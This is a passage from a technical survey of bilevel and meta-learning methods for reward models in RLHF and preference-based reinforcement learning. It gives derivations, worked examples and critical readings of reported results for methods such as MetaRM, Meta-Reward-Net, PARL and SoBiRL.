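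Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary comparisons as impossible even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers only this one-layer model and only its predicted probabilities. In the example above, the model still picks the right response. They propose recording how long the person takes to answer, since people decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times supply the missing information about preference strength, and using them improved adaptation on artificial data and on real human decisions.

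### Checking that a method learns from the user

Better accuracy after meta-training doesn't prove that a method has learned to use a person's data. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* by evolving a shared prompt that tells a language model with fixed weights how to turn a user's history into a short profile. As a control, they repeated the training with every user paired with someone else's history. On 200 new users, the evolved prompt did not significantly beat either the control or the original handwritten prompt.

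Mismatching the histories hardly changed the score used as the training objective, so that score could not reward real adaptation. Showing the model relevant past examples worked clearly better on a task of predicting a user's ratings. These results are about prompts, and Wang and colleagues have already run a similar check on some reward models by swapping labels. But Cai and colleagues' experiments include no such control, and running MRM with mismatched support sets would be an easy way to measure how much of its gain on PRISM comes from adapting to individual users.

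Adaptation can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted reward models to five simulated users, with 50 examples each. Two models that mix the outputs of several expert networks became less accurate after adapting, while a version that activates only a few experts improved.

### New domains

A reward model can also fail because the text has changed, even if people's preferences haven't. As a language model trains, its responses drift away from those in the original comparisons, and the reward model gets worse at telling them apart. MetaRM, which first appeared in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), tries to correct this without new labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, measure how far apart the reward model's scores are for different responses to the same prompt, and call this measure $J$. Each update has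 two steps:

$$\psi' = \psi + \eta \nabla J(\psi), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\psi') .$$

The first step increases the spread of scores on the new responses. The second computes the ordinary preference loss on the old comparisons at the shifted parameters, but applies its gradient to the original ones. This has the form of first-order MAML, with an inner step that goes uphill and uses no labels. For a small $\eta$, the loss at the shifted parameters is about

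$$L_{\text{pref}}(\psi) + \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\psi) \cdot \nabla J(\psi) ,$$

which is lowest when the changes that fit the old comparisons also spread out the new scores. Unlike MAML, the method never takes the inner step in use.

Dou and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and using it to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows how often human judges preferred each round's Llama model to the one before any reinforcement learning.

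| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

Performance peaked after three or four rounds and then fell. This may be because a wide spread of scores doesn't mean they are in the right order, and only the old comparisons constrain the order. The model from MetaRM's best round also beat one trained with an ordinary reward model, by 58% to 18% on harmless dialogue and 54% to 27% on summaries, with the rest ties. Because the researchers picked the best of several rounds, some of that advantage may come from extra training.

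Jia took a different approach in the same year, with a method in role B, so the reward is the outer variable. The goal is a reward that remains useful in a domain with example texts but no comparisons. The inner loop fine-tunes the language model on a domain's texts with the loss

$$-\,e^{r_\psi(x,y)/\beta}\, \log \pi_w(y \mid x) .$$

The reward sets the weight of each example. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose reward is higher by 0.69 counts twice as much. Weighting examples avoids generating new text during training and makes the inner loop differentiable. The outer loop adjusts the reward so that the fine-tuned model favors the preferred responses. In a new domain, the learned reward stays fixed and weights that domain's example texts.

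Jia tested this with an 11-billion-parameter model on product reviews from four domains and Reddit questions from 18, always holding out the test domains' comparisons. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the ones that Reddit users had preferred. Averaged over the 18 domains, the model won 67% of the time, while fine-tuning without a reward won 55%. The best alternative, which used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward model trained jointly on all the training domains, won 60%. This alternative differs from Jia's method in both how it learns the reward and how it uses it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the bilevel program. Weighted fine-tuning with the jointly trained reward would have been a better baseline. Jia's convergence proof assumes that the language model's loss is strongly convex, which is not true of a neural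 network.

### Languages as tasks

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task and aims to adapt to one with few comparisons. It applies MAML both to reward models and to DPO, where the outer loop learns a starting point for the language model itself. It also includes a joint-training baseline, which much of the work in this area lacks. The baseline uses the same data and algorithm, with the inner step size set to zero. The table shows how often a judge, a reward model trained on the full set of comparisons, preferred the trained DPO model's answers to those of the untrained model.

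| Model and target language | Comparisons in that language | MAML | Joint training | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M, Arabic | 100 | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 270M, Kannada | 100 | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 270M, French | 100 | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, French | 100 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 52.1% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, French | 40,000 | 71.4% | 73.7% | 67.4% |

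The small model was trained on four Romance languages. MAML helped it greatly with distant languages, but with French it helped hardly more than joint training did. With the larger model, MAML did slightly better than joint training at 100 comparisons, while joint training did better at 40,000 in all three languages tested. The results for reward models are less favorable to MAML than those for DPO. With thousands of comparisons, MAML beat training on the target language alone in every setting but did only about as well as joint training.

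Lin and colleagues also give what they describe as the first convergence guarantees for MAML with Bradley–Terry losses. For a linear reward, they bound the expected distance between the learned starting point and the best one by $2\alpha s/m$, where $s$ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ and $m$ is the smallest curvature of the outer loss. Their lower limit on $m$ shrinks exponentially as the maximum allowed size of the reward weights grows, because the Bradley–Terry loss is nearly flat where the model is confident. The guarantee therefore weakens as the model's predictions become more confident, and is nearly uninformative when they are close to certain.

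## Updating a reward through one step of the learner's training

In role B, the reward is the outer variable, so the outer loop must account for how changing the reward would change the agent trained on it. Training a new agent for every change to the reward would take too long, so most of the methods below differentiate through a single update of a policy or Q-function. One differentiates through up to 200.

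### A learned bonus on top of the game score

Zheng and colleagues start from tasks that already have a trusted score, such as Atari games. At every step, a neural network adds a bonus $r_\psi(s,a)$, which they call the intrinsic reward. The policy trains on the score plus the bonus, and the outer loop adjusts the bonus to raise the score alone.

Let $w$ be the policy's parameters, and let $G_t$ be the discounted sum of everything the agent receives from step $t$ onwards, with the bonus multiplied by a weight $c$. After an episode the policy takes the step

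$$w' = w + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

Only the bonus part of $G_t$ depends on $\psi$. If $J(w')$ is the updated policy's expected score and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\psi J(w') = \alpha c \sum_t \big[\nabla J(w') \cdot \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\psi r_\psi(s_i, a_i) .$$

If making action $a_t$ more likely would raise the new policy's score, the bracket is positive and this term of the sum raises the bonuses from step $t$ onwards.

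Measuring $\nabla J(w')$ directly would require a second episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the first episode and correct for the change in policy with importance sampling, which weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose a game has one move, the agent goes right with probability $\sigma(w)$, and $w$ starts at 0. The agent goes right and scores 1 while the bonus is still zero. If $\alpha = c = 1$, the policy step moves $w$ to 0.5. One more unit of bonus would have moved $w$ another 0.5, and the estimated slope of the score at the new policy is 0.47. The hypergradient is therefore $0.5 \times 0.47 = 0.235$, so the bonus for going right increases.

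The same episode both trains the policy and evaluates it, with no equivalent of the split into support and query sets. An action followed by a lucky score gets a higher bonus, although new episodes in later rounds should average out much of the luck. In this basic version, an episode with no score doesn't change the bonus, so the outer loop can't train a bonus that leads an agent to its first point.

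The bonus improved the average score in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% in nine. It also beat a constant bonus for staying alive in 13 of the games. But Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for the bonus and four values of another setting, and reported the best results. The agent without a bonus kept its default settings, so some of the gain may come from that search.

Their tests on five simulated robots are more convincing because they used the same settings throughout. They made the task harder by giving the score only once every 20 steps. The bonus clearly improved learning on four robots and made it worse on the fifth, the four-legged ant. They also trained policies on the bonus alone, using the score only in the outer loop. Compared with policies trained on both the bonus and the score, these did about as well on three robots, better on the cheetah and worse on the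 one-legged hopper. The learned bonus therefore contained enough information to train a policy by itself. But the bonus and the policy learned together in all these runs, so they don't show whether the final bonus could train a new agent.

### Meta-Reward-Net

Preference-based reinforcement learning has no trusted score to use in the outer loop. Liu and colleagues use human comparisons instead, and they differentiate through an update of the Q-function rather than the policy. Their method, Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), builds on PEBBLE, so the agent trains with soft actor-critic and keeps its past experience in a replay buffer. A bilevel update has four steps:

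1. Draw a batch of past transitions, score them with the current reward, and take one gradient step on a copy of the Q-function.
2. Use the copy's Q-values to predict the answers to the labelled comparisons, and compute the preference loss.
3. Differentiate this loss with respect to the reward parameters, through the copy's update, and change the reward to lower it.
4. Score the same batch again with the new reward, and update the real Q-function and then the policy.

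The agent updates as usual at every training step, but the bilevel update happens only once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task. The reward model also trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which Liu and colleagues call the supervised loss. They argue that the method needs both the supervised loss, to keep the reward consistent with the human answers, and the bilevel loss, to improve the Q-function.

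To derive the hypergradient, let $w$ now be the parameters of the Q-function. For one transition from $(s,a)$ to the next state $s'$, the inner loss is

$$L_{\text{in}}(w, \psi) = \big(Q_w(s,a) - r_\psi(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, taken from an older copy of the Q-function. One step of size $\alpha$ gives the trial parameters

$$\hat w = w - 2\alpha\,\big(Q_w(s,a) - r_\psi(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)\, \nabla_w Q_w(s,a) .$$

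The reward parameters enter only through $r_\psi(s,a)$. If $L_{\text{out}}$ is the preference loss computed from the copy, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\psi L_{\text{out}}(\hat w) = h\, \nabla_\psi r_\psi(s,a), \qquad h = 2\alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\hat w) \cdot \nabla_w Q_w(s,a) .$$

The hypergradient for a batch is the average of these terms. The mixed second derivative is a product of two first derivatives, as with policy gradients.

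A one-parameter example shows the sign and size. Let each situation have one feature $x$, with Q-value $wx$ and reward $\psi x$. There is no future value, $w = \psi = 0$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. For a past transition with $x = 1$, the inner loss is $(w - \psi)^2$ and the trial step gives $\hat w = 0.2\psi$, so the copy moves by 0.2 per unit of reward. In one labelled comparison, the preferred segment starts at $x = 1$ and the rejected one at $x = 0$. The preference loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat w)$, and its slope at $\hat w = 0$ is −0.5. The hypergradient is

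$$h \cdot 1 = 2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.5) \times 1 = -0.1 .$$

Because the gradient with respect to $\psi$ is negative, gradient descent increases the reward. With an outer step size of 1, $\psi$ rises to 0.1, and the real update then moves $w$ to 0.02.

Expanding $\nabla L_{\text{out}}$ shows which rewards the outer loop changes. If the copy gives the recorded answer probability $p$, and $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are the copy's Q-values at the start of the preferred and rejected segments, then

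$$h = -2\alpha\,(1-p)\,\big(\nabla Q^+ - \nabla Q^-\big) \cdot \nabla_w Q_w(s,a) .$$

The reward for a past transition therefore rises if increasing the Q-value there would also increase the preferred segment's Q-value relative to the rejected one's, even if the transition belongs to no labelled segment. The gradient of the supervised loss is computed only at labelled segments and affects other transitions through the reward network's generalization. MRN adds a second route from labelled to unlabelled behaviour, through the Q-function, which may explain why it could help when labels are scarce.

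### Limits of the single step

Liu and colleagues call their derivative implicit, but they compute it by unrolling one training step. Their bilevel program requires a Q-function that minimizes the inner loss, but the algorithm never differentiates the condition for a minimum or solves a linear system. In the example, fully training the Q-function would give $w = \psi$ and a hypergradient of −0.5 instead of −0.1. A larger outer step size could compensate for that difference, but truncation can also remove some effects of the reward entirely.

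Suppose the robot's hand reaches a door handle at the first step, the door opens at the second, and the preferred segment contains both steps. Suppose also that each step has its own reward and Q-value, as in a table. Once training has converged, the first step's Q-value equals the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the second, so either reward could explain the preference. But MRN holds the future value $\bar V$ fixed during the trial step, which is correct for that step because the older copy doesn't depend on the current reward parameters. As a result, the outer loss raises the reward for reaching the handle and leaves the reward for opening the door unchanged. With a neural network, the second reward also changes somewhat if the Q-function represents the two steps similarly.

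The supervised loss avoids this problem because it adds up the rewards over the whole segment, which is a good reason to keep it.

The outer loss also uses a Q-value in place of a segment's return. The person judges the actions in the clip, whereas $Q(s_0, a_0)$ estimates the return from taking the first action and then following the current policy. For example, one clip might start with the robot's hand at the handle and show it moving away, while another starts further off and shows it approaching. A person may prefer the second, even though a competent policy would get a higher return from the start of the first. The outer loss would then push the Q-values in the wrong direction. If two clips begin with the same state and action, their Q-values are identical, and the comparison has no effect on the outer loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that MRN cannot separate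 good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

The convergence proof gives little reassurance. It shows that the smallest squared hypergradient over $T$ iterations is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, but it assumes an inner step size proportional to $1/T$. The hypergradient is proportional to that step size, so if the gradients that make it up are bounded, its square is at most of order $1/T^2$ whether or not the reward has improved.

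### Results with few labels

Liu and colleagues tested MRN on six Meta-World tasks and three walking or running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another simulated robotics benchmark. A script used the true reward to answer every comparison correctly. They ran each method ten times on each task.

| Tasks | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Button Press, Window Open | 100 each |
| Quadruped | 700 |
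| Door Open, Drawer Open | 1,000 each |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 |

MRN learned better policies than PEBBLE and SURF, a version of PEBBLE that labels some pairs automatically and creates altered copies of labelled ones. An agent trained on the true reward still did best. MRN had one more setting to tune than PEBBLE, the interval between bilevel updates, which ranged from 1,000 steps on Walker to 10,000 on Door Open and Sweep Into.

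The advantage depended on having few labels. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Walker and Door Open with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, the methods' results converged as the number grew. One would expect this if the bilevel update mainly helps to spread scarce labels across the agent's experience.

They also measured the error of the learned Q-values, because the purpose of the outer loop is to improve the Q-function. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard deviation over ten runs.

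| Method | Walker | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| MRN | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

MRN has the lowest error of the three preference-based methods on both tasks, but the ranges overlap and the differences from PEBBLE are small. These results are therefore weak evidence that a more accurate Q-function explains MRN's better policies.

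### Tests by other groups

Two later papers used MRN as a baseline for their own methods. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, studied wrong labels, which the original experiments left out. They flipped labels at five error rates up to 30% and averaged the results over ten runs at each rate. They also tested four of the tasks with correct labels, using five runs. The first three rows of the table show returns, and the others show success rates.

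| Task | PEBBLE, wrong labels | MRN, wrong labels | PEBBLE, correct labels | MRN, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 537 | 877 | 914 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 539 | – | – |
| Quadruped | 209 | 140 | 620 | 683 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 15% | – | – |
| Hammer | 26% | 6% | 37% | 67% |

With correct labels, MRN matched or beat PEBBLE, although their spreads overlap wherever the two differ and are at least 40 points on Hammer. With wrong labels, MRN did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. A wrong label affects MRN through both the supervised loss and the Q-values, which may amplify its effect. But SURF and RUNE, a method that rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree, also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that label-saving methods rely too heavily on the labels being correct.

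Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to compare clips of attempted backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert-written reward.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested MRN and PEBBLE with correct labels on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. After a million training steps, MRN succeeded in 54% of attempts on average and PEBBLE in 53%. MRN did much better than PEBBLE on Window Open (44% against 20%) but much worse on Door Open (38% against 60%). Liu and colleagues had found MRN ahead on both tasks.

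Ni and colleagues also combined MRN and PEBBLE with other improvements. Their own method, SENIOR, selects pairs of segments with clear movement in different directions for labelling, and rewards the agent for visiting rarely seen states similar to those in the labelled segments.

| Average success rate | Built on PEBBLE | Built on MRN |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 53% | 54% |
| With RUNE | 60% | 70% |
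| With SENIOR | 86% | 97% |

MRN added only one point on its own but 10 or 11 points in combination. Perhaps the outer loop can spread useful labels but cannot make up for uninformative ones, though five runs per task are too few to be sure. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the success rate by 33 points, so the choice of questions and the agent's exploration clearly mattered more than the bilevel update.

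*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) removes the need to differentiate the learner. It derives an update similar to that of Zheng and colleagues, then replaces it with a rule that needs only sample trajectories from the current policy. The rule works with any reinforcement-learning agent, including those that don't use policy gradients.

### Rewards for language models

For language models, Jia differentiates through much longer inner runs and chooses between 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps. The inner loop trains the language model on example texts weighted by $e^{r_\psi(x,y)/\beta}$. For one such step, the hypergradient has almost the same form as in MRN:

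$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\, e^{r_\psi(x,y)/\beta}\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_w A \cdot \nabla_w \log \pi_w(y \mid x)\big]\, \nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y) ,$$

where $A$ is the updated model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and $p = \sigma(A)$. The reward of an example text rises if training harder on that text would make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. With more steps, each text's effect also passes through the later updates.

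| | Zheng and colleagues | Meta-Reward-Net | Jia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | policy | copy of the Q-function | language model |
| Updates differentiated | 1 | 1 | 50 to 200 |
| Outer objective | game score | comparisons, predicted from Q-values | comparisons, predicted from response probabilities |
| Next inner run | continues with the same agent | continues with the same agent | restarts from a fine-tuned model |

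Restarting the inner loop avoids the drawback of warm starts, which helps when a reward has to work in new domains. Jia's inner loop always begins with a model fine-tuned on the domain's texts, and so does training in a new domain.

In domains held out from reward training, the resulting language models gave the preferred response a higher length-adjusted probability in 86% of comparisons for product reviews and 75% for Reddit questions. In the training domains, they did so in more than 90% of comparisons for both types of text.

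A larger $\beta$ worked better throughout the tested range, from 0.1 to 8. At $\beta = 0.1$, a text whose reward is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight, while at $\beta = 8$ it gets only 13% more. Jia connects the result to a convergence bound of the form $1/K + 1/\beta^2$ plus a constant, where $K$ is the number of outer steps. But the hypergradient contains the factor $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ makes it small partly by weakening the reward's influence. As with MRN's theorem, a small hypergradient is therefore not evidence of a good reward. The extreme weights at small $\beta$ are a more direct explanation for the experimental result.

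A paper may also describe reward learning as bilevel without differentiating through a policy update. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an inner loop that trains a language model on each task and an outer loop that learns an addition to its reward. The published algorithm, however, trains this addition directly on preferred and rejected responses before it starts training the language model. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with this reward scored 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, against 86.9% for the best baseline. The gain can't come from a hypergradient through the model's training, because the algorithm doesn't compute one.

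Many researchers avoid such hypergradients because of the computation they require. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reason for alternating between updates of the reward and the language model, holding each fixed while the other changes. *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the outer loop but treats the inner training run as a black box. A language model writes reward functions, a policy trains on them, and the policy's performance serves as the reward for training the language model. "Differentiable" refers to the policy-gradient update of the language model, which doesn't involve unrolling the policy's training.

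Alternating updates require less computation, but they don't account for how the reward changes the policy. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods on a small task, training a language model to write positive tweets from pairwise preferences. Standard training, which fits the reward model and then freezes it, did substantially worse than a method that accounts for the reward's effect on the language model. According to the paper, alternating updates can also get stuck at a poor solution when the partial gradient they follow points in a different direction from the full hypergradient.

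## Updating a reward through a fully trained policy

A reward can improve an agent over one update and still be a poor reward to train on for a million steps. Several methods therefore evaluate a reward by the behaviour of a policy that has finished training on it. The inner loop trains the policy to optimality, and the outer loss comes from trajectories that this policy generates:

$$\min_\psi\; F(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi^1,\xi^2 \sim \pi_\psi}\big[\ell(\xi^1,\xi^2;\psi)\big], \qquad \pi_\psi = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\psi).$$

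Here $J(\pi,\psi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the reward with parameters $\psi$, and $\xi$ is a trajectory ($\tau$ will be a temperature). In preference learning, $\ell$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair of trajectories, averaged over the answers a person might give. When there is a trusted score instead, $\ell$ is the negative of that score.

A different reward produces a different policy, which produces different data for the outer loss, whereas in ridge regression the validation data are the same for every penalty strength.

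### The direct part and the sampling part

The outer loss is a sum over all possible pairs of trajectories, each with its probability $P_\psi$ multiplied by its loss. Both factors depend on $\psi$, so the product rule gives two terms. Writing $\nabla P_\psi$ as $P_\psi \nabla \log P_\psi$ turns both into averages over trajectories:

$$\nabla F(\psi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\psi \ell(\xi^1,\xi^2;\psi)\big]}_{\text{direct part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\xi^1,\xi^2;\psi) \sum_{i,t} \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)\Big]}_{\text{sampling part}} .$$

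The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the reward. The direct part is ordinary reward fitting on the sampled trajectories. The sampling part changes the reward so that the trained policy generates high-loss pairs less often. It is noisy because it multiplies each pair's loss by a sum over every action in both trajectories. Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average.

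The hard factor is $\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi$, the response of an optimal policy to its reward.

### A policy with two actions

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$. The agent also earns a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, which pays it for keeping its choices varied. Its best policy picks action 1 with probability

$$p = \sigma\big((\psi_1 - \psi_2)/\tau\big), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial \psi_1} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau} .$$

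Only the ratio of the gap to the temperature $\tau$ affects $p$. At a tie, the sensitivity is 0.5 with $\tau = 0.5$ and 2.5 with $\tau = 0.1$. At a gap of 1 with $\tau = 0.1$, it is about 0.0005, so a nearly deterministic policy gives the outer loop almost no signal. Lowering the temperature concentrates the response around ties. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy switches abruptly at the tie and doesn't respond anywhere else.

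Now add a person who always prefers action 1, and let each trajectory be a single action. Two trajectories differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. If they are the same, the reward model can only guess, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If they differ, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)$. With $\tau = 0.5$ the derivatives in $\psi_1$ are:

| Gap $\psi_1 - \psi_2$ | Probability of action 1 | Direct part | Sampling part | Total |
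|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0 | −0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.148 | 0.080 | −0.069 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.056 | 0.122 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.004 | 0.039 | 0.034 |

Gradient descent widens the gap when the total is negative. The direct part always widens it. The sampling part narrows any positive gap, because a less decisive policy produces more pairs of different actions, which are easier to rank than pairs of identical ones. The two parts cancel at a gap of about 0.68, where the agent picks the worse action 20% of the time although the person never prefers it. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 only reduces this to 18%. Reward fitting alone would keep widening the gap until the agent almost always chose action 1.

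So the complete hypergradient is correct for this loss but leads to worse behaviour. Identical pairs are an extreme case, but in larger tasks two equally good trajectories are also hard to rank. The preference loss causes the problem. If the outer objective is instead a trusted score of 1 for action 1, the hypergradient has no direct part, and the sampling part, $-p(1-p)/\tau$, always has the right sign.

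### PARL's case against standard pipelines

Standard preference-based pipelines fit a reward using only the direct part of the gradient. Chakraborty and colleagues designed *PARL* to include the sampling part as well. Standard pipelines collect new trajectories after the policy changes, so later reward updates use the shifted data, but each update is computed without accounting for how it will shift the data.

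The paper's algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps on the current reward and then updates the reward with both parts. It computes the policy's response by implicit differentiation, which requires the Hessian of the expected return in the policy parameters and the mixed derivative.

The experiments used Walker, Door Open and Button Press, with five runs each. A simulated teacher answered according to the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness deliberately added. A-PARL earned higher returns than PEBBLE and SURF, came close to an agent trained on the true reward, and reduced the samples needed by up to 63%. After half a million steps, A-PARL's robot could open the door, while PEBBLE's was stuck.

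These gains are large, but they were measured by comparing whole methods. Running A-PARL without the sampling part would show how much that part contributes. The two-action example also casts doubt on the explanation, because the sampling part makes the behaviour worse there.

Other researchers object mainly to PARL's mathematical assumptions, which are that each reward has a unique best policy, that the Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero, and that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds with one constant throughout. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) point out in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that the inner problem in reinforcement learning isn't convex, so the implicit gradient may not be well defined. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) add in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* that researchers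 have proved only a non-uniform version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, in which the constant can vary with the policy.

For the two-action policy $p = \sigma(w)$, the return without an entropy bonus keeps rising as $w$ grows, so no finite $w$ is optimal. With the bonus, the optimum is $w = (\psi_1 - \psi_2)/\tau$, where the curvature has size $\tau p(1-p)$. If $\psi_1 - \psi_2 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the implicit formula divides a mixed derivative of 0.000045 by a curvature of 0.0000045 to get the correct answer, 10. This division is unworkable when both numbers are estimated from sampled trajectories. PARL proves that the average squared hypergradient falls like $1/T$ over $T$ outer steps, but the proof assumes exact values for all these derivatives.

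### The same term in reinforcement-learning MAML

MAML has a sampling term too when its tasks are reinforcement-learning problems, because the support set consists of trajectories from the starting policy. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of that policy and $R(\xi)$ the return of one trajectory. The inner step is $w' = \theta + \alpha\nabla J(\theta)$, so the hypergradient contains the factor $I + \alpha\nabla^2 J(\theta)$, with

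$$\nabla^2 J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\xi)\,\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(\xi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\xi)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\xi)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\xi)^\top\big] .$$

The last term exists because changing $\theta$ changes which trajectories the agent collects. A program normally estimates $\nabla J$ by averaging $R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over a sample. Automatic differentiation of that average treats the sample as fixed and returns only the first term.

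Omitting the second term can reverse the sign of the second derivative. For example, if a policy goes right with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.2$ and only going right earns a reward of 1, the true second derivative of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is 0.096. The first term alone is −0.032, and the missing term is 0.128.

DiCE, an estimator from 2018, restores the missing term by multiplying each reward by

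$$\exp\big(\log\pi_\theta - [\log\pi_\theta]_{\text{fixed}}\big),$$

where $\log\pi_\theta$ covers all the actions up to that reward and the program treats the bracketed copy as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so the estimated return stays the same. Its first derivative is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and its second derivative contains both terms of the formula. Repeated differentiation therefore gives unbiased estimates of every order, though they are noisy over long trajectories.

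ProMP, also from 2018, reduces the noise but introduces some bias. It multiplies each action's own probability ratio by the return that follows that action. This keeps both kinds of second derivative for a single action but omits the interactions between changes to that action and changes to later ones. ProMP also limits how far each update can move the policy.

These estimators handle a few inner policy-gradient steps. They don't supply the response of a fully trained policy, which reward learning needs here.

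### Differentiating a fixed point

Yang and colleagues obtain that response without the Hessian of the return. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions satisfies

$$\pi_\psi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a e^{(r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')])/\tau},$$

where $V(s)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The equation for $V$ is a fixed-point equation, since $V$ appears on both sides. Applying its right-hand side to two different guesses for $V$ shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. It therefore has exactly one solution, and that solution has a derivative in $\psi$, even though the return isn't concave in the policy.

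Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\psi(a\mid s)\big(\nabla r_\psi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla V(s')]\big) .$$

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, with the reward replaced by its gradient. So $\nabla V(s)$ is the discounted sum of reward gradients that the trained policy collects from $s$ onwards, and $\nabla Q(s,a)$ is the same sum after starting with action $a$. The policy's own change makes no difference to first order because the policy is already optimal. The factor in the sampling part becomes

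$$\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(a\mid s) = \frac{\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)}{\tau} ,$$

which needs only first derivatives of the reward. In the two-action example the derivatives in $\psi_1$ are 1 for $Q$ of action 1 and $p$ for $V$, so the formula gives $(1-p)/\tau$, as it should.

Yang and colleagues' main algorithm, SoBiRL, brings the squared norm of the hypergradient down to $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon$ outer steps, each with about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ inner iterations. A version for sampled data needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples. They tested SoBiRL on three Atari games and three simulated robots, with 3,000 pairs of trajectories and five runs. HPGD, another 2024 method, estimates the same kind of hypergradient from samples.

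| Task | Alternating updates | Penalty method | HPGD | SoBiRL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 6,798 | 7,504 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 562 | 651 | 728 | 747 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 484 | 554 | 602 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,023 | 3,976 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,488 | 2,996 | 4,552 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,803 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

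The alternating method comes from Christiano and colleagues, and the penalty method from Shen and colleagues. The three methods that account for the policy's response beat alternating updates in 17 of 18 comparisons, although many of the ranges overlap. This is the broadest evidence so far that the response is worth accounting for. Yang and colleagues describe SoBiRL as on a par with training on the true reward, but it scored clearly lower on most of the tasks.

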